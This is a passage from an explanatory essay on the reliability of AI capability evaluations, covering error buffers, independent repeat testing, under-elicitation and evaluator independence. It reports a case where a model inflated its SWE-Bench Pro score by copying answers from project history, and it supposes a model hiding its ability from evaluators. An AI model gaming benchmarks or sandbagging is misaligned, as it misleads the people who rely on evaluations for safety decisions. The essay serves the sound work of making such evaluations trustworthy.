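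Current tests may also overstate what models can do, which would leave a hidden safety margin. Most tests use tasks that a computer can score, and models do worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that the usual forecasts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete. If he is right, a threshold for automated research has more margin than the scores suggest. But this margin could shrink as models improve at open-ended work, and it does not help with dangers such as cyberattacks, where success is often easy to check.

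The 1.5 factor for aircraft also began without a derivation, but a long record of flights supported it. AI tests have not stayed in use long enough to build a similar record. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified for 18 months and recommended its successor for less than five. METR released its enlarged set of tasks in January 2026 and declared high values unreliable in May. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A developer could still start with a buffer of 3 or 4 and revise it as errors are found, provided that evaluators publish their corrections, as Epoch AI and METR have done.

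### A second test or a larger buffer

Repeating a test independently often takes up less time than adding a larger buffer. In the illustration, each doubling of the error factor moves the alarm four months earlier, while another time-horizon test might take a few weeks. If four evaluators each have a typical error factor of 2 and their errors are independent, averaging their results on a logarithmic scale gives an error factor of 2^(1/√4), or about 1.4. The buffer then falls from 3.4 to 2.4, and the alarm comes five months early instead of seven.

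Poor settings only lower a score, so for a safety decision, evaluators should correct for under-elicitation by taking the highest result they can obtain without cheating, rather than an average. GPT-5.6 Sol's two results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games average about 26 percent, which is a third lower than the better result.

Repeating an evaluation only helps if the repeat can go wrong in a different way. Ten evaluators with the same faulty answer key will all reject the same correct answers, so it is better to review the problems or use a different test. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a case where comparing results across tests exposed an error. One of the company's models improved by 20 percent on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend but not on other benchmarks. This made the staff suspicious, and they found that the model was copying answers from the project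 history.

The evaluator also needs good access and the freedom to publish. METR estimated Anthropic's rate of progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, compared with 1.7 in the company's own report. METR's figure differed because it included models that Anthropic had not released. But in the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot properly check the figure. METR says it did not change the conclusions of its June evaluation for OpenAI after the company's review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

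A larger buffer is better than repeated testing when repetition cannot reveal the error, for example if a model hides its ability from every evaluator or if they all lack a technique that attackers later discover. A larger buffer also helps if ability grows faster than evaluators can arrange another test.
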